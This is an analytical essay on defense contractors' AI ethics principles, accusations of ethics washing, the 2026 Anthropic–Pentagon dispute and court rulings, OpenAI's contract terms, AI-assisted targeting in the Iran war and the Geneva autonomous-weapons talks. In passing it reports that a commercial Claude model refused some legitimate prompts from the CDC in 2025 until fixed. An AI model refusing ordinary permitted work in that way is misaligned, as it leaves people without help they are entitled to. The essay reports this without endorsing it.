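The 2019 PAX survey of 50 companies gives some idea of how typical the texts selected above are. PAX chose companies among the 20 largest in two rankings of arms producers, lower-ranked firms that worked on unmanned or increasingly autonomous systems, and a dozen smaller specialists. It combined the companies' answers with public information about their products.

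Eleven companies responded and eight answered the questions. Among the rest, the Israeli firm Elbit said it could not go beyond its published information, and Israel Aerospace Industries chose not to take part. PAX rated Leonardo, Milrem, QinetiQ and Arquus as best practice. BAE, Northrop, Thales and ST Engineering said they weren't making lethal autonomous weapons, but PAX found their positions less clear. It put Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the "high concern" group.

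The ratings depend more on clear wording than on restraint. Leonardo got the best rating although it partly owns the company that makes Brimstone and accepts weapons that a person only supervises. Slijper admits that some of the four may still make weapons with a degree of autonomy. DefendTex, an Australian maker of a grenade-sized drone, did not get the best rating, but it said elsewhere that its weapon would never attack without a person's confirmation because the Australian defense ministry has strict rules on autonomy. That limit came from the customer and owed little to the company's own ethics.

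Technology companies did only a little better. PAX put similar questions to 50 of them and published the results that August. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) reported that seven followed best practice, including Google. Google had let a Pentagon contract lapse after staff protests, but it did not depend on military customers as the primes did.

PAX returned to the subject in 2026 in a report with Privacy International, which devotes a chapter to the prime contractors. It found none that sets limits on US government contracts for increasingly autonomous weapons. A company could have negotiated a private restriction, but a limit that neither the public nor the company's own engineers can cite would do little to restrain anyone. The finding is particularly awkward for BAE because the United States is its largest market. If the company still applied its 2018 sentence literally,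 the limit would show in its American contracts.

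## The charge of ethics washing and the replies

A contractor that publishes AI principles but sets no limits in its weapons contracts invites the charge of ethics washing. Critics use the term to mean that the principles are empty, that they serve to put off binding law, or that they make weapons work respectable to staff, investors and the public. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a contractor could be guilty of one but not the others.

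### Where the term came from

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner objected that companies and governments had begun to treat ethics as an easier alternative to regulation. One of Wagner's examples was a panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, repeatedly said that the company behaved ethically. She blamed the British government for a scandal in which health data on 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis.

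Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had tried to write "red lines" into the European Commission's AI guidelines, defined ethics washing more narrowly. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, he described it as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). By this definition, a company's purpose matters more than the quality of its text. Times Higher Education reported that he also told university leaders that technology firms were funding academic research to create an illusion of action. Metzinger thought industry had dominated the Commission's guidelines, but he still called them "much better than anything China or the USA have".

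Later writers widened the term. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) adds the aim of reducing public scrutiny. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for any case in which ethics helps a company's reputation without constraining the company, even if the company never considered regulation.

The wider meaning of "ethics washing" fits defense better. A consumer technology company in 2018 had good reason to fear new regulation, but a defense contractor's main customer is the government, which already writes the rules, licenses the exports and wants the product. The contractor may therefore have little to gain from delaying a law that the government doesn't intend to pass.

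Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies were using "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, but also warned against "ethics bashing", the habit of trivializing ethics and moral philosophy altogether. The warning applies to weapons too. A critic who dismisses every contractor's principles as washing treats QinetiQ, whose board ruled out any system able to fire without a person, the same as a company that only publishes a slogan. QinetiQ would then have less reason to keep its rule.

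### Are the principles empty?

A principle is empty if the company would have built and sold the same things without it. Records of a contractor refusing an order or redesigning a weapon because of its principles would refute the charge of ethics washing. The charge would be supported if a product plainly violated the company's own written principles and nobody faced consequences.

Based on wording alone, the charge of ethics washing fits Lockheed Martin better than QinetiQ. Lockheed Martin's principles could allow the sale of a drone that picks its own targets, which QinetiQ's policy would block. There is less evidence about conduct. No arms maker gave Amnesty International an example of a customer it had refused, but some may have turned down orders without disclosing it.

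Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling "thick" commitments from "thin" ones, and applying them doesn't require a security clearance. They are meant for human rights policies as well as ethics principles, so they also apply to Northrop Grumman, whose human rights policy is the closest it comes to limiting its own products.

| Wagner's criterion | Lockheed Martin's AI commitments | Northrop Grumman's human rights policy |
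| --- | --- | --- |
| Early and regular involvement of all relevant stakeholders | Names no outside participants | Shareholders pressed for fuller disclosure years after adoption |
| Independent outside oversight | An internal committee and two senior vice presidents | A board committee, with optional audits |
| Openness about why decisions were taken | No published decisions | No example of a refused sale |
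| A stable list of standards, with reasons for the choice | The Pentagon's five principles, which the Pentagon can change | Named weapons, two of them defined by treaty |
| No substitution of ethics for human rights | Separate human rights commitments | Cites the UN's principles on business and human rights |
| A clear statement on conflicts with the law | Follows US law and policy | Declines unacceptable deals even where the law allows them |

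Neither company has the outside oversight that Wagner treats as a minimum. Northrop does better on the last criterion. But the criteria concern how a company makes and enforces its commitments, so a company could meet all six without changing any of its weapons.

Critics also have to make the charge company by company. Taylor and Dencik interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020) and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. They studied commercial data, but the gap between QinetiQ and Lockheed suggests that the finding also holds for weapons makers.

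According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, technology companies commonly publish ethical values while product roadmaps and release dates determine what they do. Neo-primes have particularly demanding schedules. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), Elke Schwarz explains that venture-backed companies usually raise money every 12 to 18 months and must show fast growth each time. Since about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns, investors push all their companies to behave like the rare big winner. Schwarz, a political theorist and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that this rewards overpromising and a tolerance for error.

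The Recursive's *Europe's defense tech debate needs context, not moral panic* replies directly to Schwarz that "speed does not equal recklessness" and that every credible investor accepts the need for accountability and robust guardrails. A company that updates its software every week can fix a dangerous fault sooner than one that updates it every two years. Schwarz's argument is about incentives, and it would be much stronger with a documented case of a start-up that dropped a safeguard to meet a funding deadline. But the investors' side offers only an assurance, and the dispute is about whether such assurances can be trusted.

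### Do they delay binding law?

To confirm this charge, a critic would need records of companies citing their principles as a reason to postpone a particular law, and evidence that the law was then delayed or weakened. Requests from companies for binding rules would count against the charge.

The European expert group that dropped Metzinger's red lines is the best-documented case. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 company employees among its 52 members, or 26 if lobbying associations are included, and only four experts in ethics. The published guidelines are not binding. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but that discussion stopped in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time.

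The ethics text delayed work on the law for some months, apparently because of a deadline. Klöver and Fanta note that Digitaleurope, a lobbying association that saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause. The EU still passed binding law, the AI Act, but it does not cover weapons, over which the EU has little authority.

Metzinger also accused politicians of using ethics as a substitute for regulation, and this charge seems more accurate for weapons. The Pentagon chose in 2012 not to ban autonomous weapons, years before Lockheed or BAE published anything about AI ethics. Contractors' principles therefore can't have caused that choice, though they may help governments defend it. Industry has also been divided, since the main German industry association asked its government in 2019 to push for a binding ban.

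The clearest delay in regulating the defense industry concerns fraud. Mandatory disclosure took effect 19 years after Defense Secretary Richard Cheney withdrew a proposed rule on ethics programs in favor of voluntary codes. The industry had already signed its own pact, which made his decision much easier to justify.

In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt openly propose 11 principles for armed forces and their contractors in place of a ban. This comes close to Metzinger's definition of ethics washing, except that they also want international law to regulate each autonomous weapon. They say the campaign for a ban delayed constructive talks and discouraged contractors from writing principles, because it treated every military use as beyond repair. Two of the three work for Australia's defense department, so they are hardly neutral, but neither is the campaign. It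 is impossible to know which side caused more delay, because nobody can observe what states would have agreed to without one or the other.

### Do they make weapons work respectable?

This charge would hold if engineers, investors or members of the public who used to avoid weapons changed their minds and gave the principles as a reason. It would fail if they changed their minds for other reasons or had never objected.

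The most useful evidence on companies comes from a doctoral thesis that went online in October 2025, although the research is older. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed 111 AI firms and then interviewed 15 of the participants. The survey used a seven-point scale, and the table combines all degrees of agreement into one figure and all degrees of disagreement into another.

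| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics in AI is important to the company | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| The company trusts the Pentagon to use AI ethically | 76.4% | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| The company is comfortable with lethal use of its product | 64.5% | 24.5% | 10.9% |
| A Pentagon contract would harm the company's image | 9.0% | 14.4% | 76.6% |

None of the 15 interviewees called ethics an absolute deal breaker, but several from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even with a person in control. An interviewee from a large firm was happy to sell the Pentagon the equivalent of cars but thought tanks were "probably a different thing". The study found that such limits rarely decide whether a firm works with the Pentagon at all, while intellectual property often does. One interviewee said that clauses giving the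 government broad rights over a company's software "would absolutely be a deal breaker".

Few of these firms felt that military work carried a stigma that principles would need to remove. People from both start-ups and large corporations told Bowne that supplying the Pentagon gave them credibility in other markets, though a few worried that lethal use would drive away civilian customers. Not all of the interviewees knew the Pentagon's AI principles. Several who discussed them thought more highly of them because the laws of war back them, and companies' own principles usually lack that backing.

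Bowne was serving in the US military when he did the study, and the firms willing to answer his questions about the Pentagon as a customer were probably better disposed to it than most. He also asked business decision-makers, whereas the best-known revolt, at Google in 2018, came from the staff. Google responded by publishing AI principles, including a pledge not to build weapons, but according to Galliott and colleagues this didn't end the discontent inside the company. Google may have wanted respectability, but the principles earned it little among the people who had objected.

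Investors have changed their minds more visibly. Schwarz writes that venture capital stayed out of defense for about three decades, partly because civilian software paid better and partly because investors saw war as a moral and reputational risk. US funding for military start-ups then more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Schwarz attributes the turn to investors' need for new places to invest, the spread of software with both civilian and military uses, and Pentagon programs that courted start-ups, and does not list published ethics principles as a cause.

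Schwarz (2026) argues in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* that the weapons business seems normal because people talk about war and commercial competition in the same terms. One example is Palantir's slogan, "The Primacy of Winning". The charge is serious, but it concerns marketing and patriotism more than ethics washing. Anduril has no standalone AI ethics policy, yet it has grown faster than almost any other arms maker. Large asset managers also seem to need little persuading to invest in the industry. According to Phenomenal World (2026), BlackRock and Vanguard hold investments in both American prime contractors and Chinese military firms that the Pentagon has blacklisted.

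### Engineers' knowledge and a public standard

The best reason to let contractors write norms is that their engineers know how the weapons fail. Galliott and colleagues add that so many programmers, testers and officers share responsibility for an autonomous weapon that nobody may have to answer for a bad design. They want a professional ethic that reaches all these people, and such an ethic is easier to teach through a company than through a treaty.

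If this argument explained why contractors publish principles, the principles would contain some of that knowledge, but the public statements of Lockheed, BAE and Thales set no error rate and describe no test that a weapon has to pass. QinetiQ's statement is a partial exception, because a rule about what a machine is *capable* of could only come from someone who had thought about how a customer might change its settings. Otherwise, the argument supports having officials write the rule while contractors provide test data and let their engineers advise. An engineer's frank opinion may also differ from the version the sales department approves.

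Contractors can also say that publishing a principle lets staff and critics hold them to it. PAX accepts this in practice, giving its best rating to companies with clear public positions. Its researcher could catch BAE's change of wording only because BAE had put both versions in writing. Northrop's shareholders used its human rights policy to press the company before it gave up its cluster munitions contract.

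That contract was small, and BAE faced no consequences. The reply is still a good one, but it applies only to texts precise enough to be violated. Thales's promise that humans always remain in control is too vague to be much use to an employee raising an objection at a meeting. A company with no published position can't be caught contradicting one, although PAX did mark companies down for not answering.

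### Who has the right to decide

General Dynamics and others hold that elected governments should decide how weapons are used, a position that is hard to fault in principle. Galliott and colleagues base the authority to develop autonomous weapons on the social contract, under which armed forces answer to the state and the state to the public. They add that an autonomous weapon can carry out the decisions of legitimate leaders more exactly than older weapons, because its settings can change during a mission. A chief executive who blocked a lawful operation would be overriding that chain of authority without a mandate. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 made the question of who should decide urgent.

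But the argument that a contractor's unelected board should not veto the use of a missile counts equally against contractors writing norms, such as the definition of "autonomous weapon." A company applies the argument selectively if it invokes elected government when campaigners ask it for limits and then helps to draft its government's principles.

Lobbying is a milder case because elected officials still make the final decision and hear from others, as they did when Anduril asked the Senate to regulate the use of autonomous weapons more than their development. The problem is worse when people with a stake in military sales write a text that officials adopt with few changes, as largely happened with the Pentagon's principles. A contractor that took the argument seriously would testify in public, declare its interest and leave the drafting to officials.

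The argument also proves less about refusals than its users suggest. A company that declines to sell a product isn't governing anyone, because the government can buy from a competitor or change the law. A refusal comes close to a veto only when there is no other supplier, which does happen in a market this concentrated. The argument doesn't support sales to unelected governments. Taken literally, it would commit American and British prime contractors to something like the policy of the German start-up Helsing, which sells only to democracies, and they would lose Saudi Arabia as a customer. It also leaves out the civilians near the target, who can't vote in the country that fires the weapon.

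### Luckey and the cost of refusing

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, makes a moral argument against refusing to supply weapons: "There's no moral high ground in using inferior technology" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*). If an army is going to fight anyway, a company that withholds a better weapon leaves soldiers with worse protection and may leave civilians under less accurate fire. Few people would thank an engineer who refused on principle to build an active protection system that stops rockets from hitting crowded vehicles.

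Galliott and colleagues give an even better example, MinAI, short for "minimally just AI". A person orders the attack as usual, and the AI can only cancel it, which it does if it detects surrendering troops or a protected symbol such as the Red Cross. If the detection works, an army that rejected all AI in weapons would kill people whom MinAI would have saved.

Whether a new weapon is better is a factual question, though, and the answer depends on error rates that contractors and armed forces seldom publish. It also depends on how often the weapon is used. Suppose an old weapon kills two civilians per strike and its replacement kills one. If the replacement is so cheap and so safe for its users that commanders order 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. Better weapons could also reduce civilian deaths by ending a war sooner, and Luckey gives no reason to expect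 one outcome over the other.

Luckey's argument is strong against a company that refuses all military work but weak against one that builds weapons and limits what they may do, since MinAI is itself a limit on a weapon, and somebody had to think of it and insist on it. Schwarz, in *The Silicon Valley venture capitalists*, quotes Luckey calling himself a propagandist who will "twist the truth". That is a reason to check his facts, but it doesn't make his argument better or worse.

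### Principles that would bind contractors

*Taming the Killer Robot* proposes 11 principles for both the Pentagon and private contractors, because contractors had made no effort equivalent to the five principles the Pentagon had adopted. Several repeat familiar themes such as unjust bias and explainability. Others ask for more, such as outside certification that a weapon is safe and the ability to fail without doing harm, for instance by isolating the fire control unit or shutting down when the weapon detects damage. The principle on human control asks that people remain accountable for the decision to use the weapon, but it is looser than QinetiQ's policy because it doesn't require anyone in or on the loop when the weapon strikes.

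Galliott and colleagues anticipate the charge of ethics washing. They concede that it is often unclear who has the authority to enforce ethics principles, and propose a panel of independent experts who would audit classified work and publish redacted reports. This is better than a committee of the company's own managers, and it accounts for secrecy. They offer poor evidence that the panel would work, citing Google's AI ethics board, which the company disbanded after little more than a week amid a public outcry over its members and did not replace. The episode shows that bad publicity can hurt a large company, but the board never oversaw anything. Experts on a weapons panel would also need clearances from the government that was buying the weapon.

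Certification is the more promising part of the proposal. Manufacturers of civilian electronics already accept that inspectors must approve a product before sale, and the same could apply to targeting systems. Under the proposal, the standard would preferably be set by an international body, or alternatively by allied militaries. Contractors would supply the test data and meet the standard, but they would not write it.

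## Suppliers' limits under pressure, 2025 and 2026

The prime contractors' AI principles rule out so little that few customers have had reason to fight them. The limits that obstructed customers came mostly from software companies, which often write usage restrictions (contract or policy terms that bar certain uses of a product). Unlike a missile maker, a software company can sometimes switch its product off after the sale.

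### Google and Microsoft

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. They also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever "build warfare technology", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies designed mainly to injure people.

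Google deleted those exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, co-wrote the explanation that countries were competing for leadership in AI and democracies should win. That July the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had also dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

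Google's ban excluded products that other companies were selling, which most of the prime contractors' texts do not do. But the ban was company policy, so Google could delete it without anyone else's agreement.

Microsoft enforced its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft's other Israeli contracts continued.

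Journalists found the breach, and Microsoft said it checked their story against its own business records without reading the customer's files. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the recordings elsewhere, so Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance but probably didn't end it. Still, the company had a written term, evidence of a breach and a service it could turn off. It also depended much less on Israel's defense ministry than an American prime contractor depends on the Pentagon.

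### Two clauses in Anthropic's contract

In 2024, American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

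By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The limits caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the $200 million contract.

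In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that demand into general policy. In a section of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

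Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

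Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on March 3.

### The reasons on each side

The government's best argument was about control during combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander would want to depend on reaching a vendor during a missile attack. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

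Thayer (2026) made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves the military uncertain about what it can do.

In his March 2 memorandum, Michael also complained that Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. The second complaint was weak because it referred to an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to another vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company had no objection.

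Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by telling Michael that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

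Anthropic's limits were narrow. Poulson, an independent journalist, quotes Amodei's support on February 26 for using AI in "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", so the surveillance clause protected only Americans. The argument about weapons depended on how reliable the models were at the time and would weaken as they improved, whereas Google's 2018 ban applied regardless of how good the technology became.

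Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, but they disagreed about whether a company that refuses a contract term should lose more than the contract.

In June, Michael said AI companies "have a responsibility" to be careful about how models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can be used for cyberattacks, could be weaponized (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His position is consistent if this duty applies to what companies release to the world but not to the American military's use of their models.

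### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI signed its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and said it had secured three limits. Its spokesman later said the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions".

OpenAI defended the deal in a post the next day. It argued that it had better protection than contract language alone, because the models would run in the cloud with its own safety software and employees with security clearances would be involved. A cloud model is also poorly suited to a weapon that has to work without a connection. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

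The part of the contract that OpenAI published is weaker than that list. It allows use for all lawful purposes and bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each strike. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). So the clause may forbid very little that the Pentagon would want to do. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood in February, so a later loosening would not apply to its models, but this would help only if those rules were strict.

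The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts of all four companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to Biddle, all four agreements provide for the company and the military to exchange information. OpenAI's amendment of February 27 also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The amendment's "System Oversight" section might show how anyone checks the limits, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

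One document in the release asks OpenAI for models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether this was the final contract. OpenAI said the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had given it the final text.

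Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, read the phrase as probably meaning few or no safeguards. It could also mean only that the model would refuse fewer legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. An army has even more reason to want a model that will discuss targets, because the public version of ChatGPT declines to rank them. Still, the request shows that a model's refusals are negotiable, and OpenAI defended its deal partly by citing its own safety software.

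On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement permitted "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms that he had refused Anthropic. The answer matters for judging OpenAI's case, because if he had, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from companies it liked better.

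### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March. The administration then removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no hearing first. She also found that no statute let Hegseth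 order every military contractor to boycott a company.

Much of the government's case had collapsed by then. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, so the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin also cited an email about the new contract that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation: "I think we are very close here."

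But she noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling doesn't require it to buy Claude or accept a limit on Claude's use.

The Washington court was more deferential. In April, while the country was at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. By then the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the order as printed by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Todd Blanche of the Justice Department called the refusal "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk under the act, according to Bot Mutiny's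 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's decision protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on civilian work. The Washington decision lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

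Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

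The damage could spread beyond Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

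Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a supplier refusing a lawful demand from its own government at a serious cost. The company estimated that, without court protection, the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic could take that risk because most of its customers are civilian. A prime contractor that gets most of its revenue from the US government probably could not, which helps explain why none of the primes has tried anything similar.

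### A person at the end of the process

In his statement of February 26, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and called those used in Ukraine vital. His definition would allow Claude to sort sensor data, pick out likely targets, rank them and recommend a weapon for each, as long as an officer approves the strike. OpenAI's clause has a similar gap, because a system that recommends a target to an officer doesn't "independently direct" anything.

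There are decent reasons to draw the line at the last step. A person can catch an obvious mistake, and somebody has to answer for the decision. A contract can't easily forbid a weapon from being "90 percent autonomous", since nobody knows how to measure that. But such a rule doesn't specify how carefully the person must look, and the software lets people find targets much faster than before.

The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on February 28, 2026. By then Maven, the program that Google left, had become a targeting system built by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds.

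That rate alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without checking them. If each target took one reviewer ten minutes, 14 people on 12-hour shifts could review 1,000 targets in a day. But checking whether a building has changed use since the last satellite image might take two hours, and then the military would need about 167 reviewers. The phrase "human in the loop" fits both arrangements. A limit could distinguish between them by setting a minimum review time and a maximum image age, but no published contract term does this.

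### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, what that person saw, or whether Claude had any part. Claude had been among the few AI models available on classified systems, through Palantir's Maven platform, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US command in the region used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". The war began the day after Hegseth's ban, but the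 ban allowed the Pentagon itself to keep using Claude for up to six months.

When asked about the school, Amodei said he didn't know whether the military had used Claude. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it shows how little a supplier can do to enforce a limit it can't monitor.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This may well be true. If the military's records still showed the building as something else, Maven could have displayed the wrong information while working as designed. But the Pentagon has not released the evidence, which weakens both Palantir's claim and any claim that the software was to blame.

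The strike probably didn't break any supplier's limit. The military says that humans make the final decisions, and if one did here, the strike was not fully autonomous under Anthropic's definition or OpenAI's. Palantir's principles don't exclude any kind of military work. The Pentagon's principles of traceability and reliability are more relevant, because they should let investigators reconstruct what the system showed and when someone last updated the data. But those principles apply to the department itself, which decides whether to publish what investigators find.

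Limits on large AI models may also not cover the weapons that most resemble "killer robots". Biddle mentions an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips. A drone can recognize a vehicle with a small image model, so its maker doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Geneva, Shenzhen and Washington

Binding rules would spare companies from choosing between keeping a limit and keeping a customer. Governments tried to start negotiating such rules in November 2026, at a Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support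 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates scaled back the text over the last two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Delegates tried a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, under the draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

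Løvold supports a treaty and is scathing about the result, but other accounts agree on the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), work on the text will continue until 2028, and the expert group drafting it will recommend whether it should be binding.

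Supporters could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia would probably stay out, at least at first, so it would not cover the largest arms makers. The history of Textron's cluster bomb suggests that such a treaty can still shrink a weapon's export market and make the weapon harder for governments to defend.

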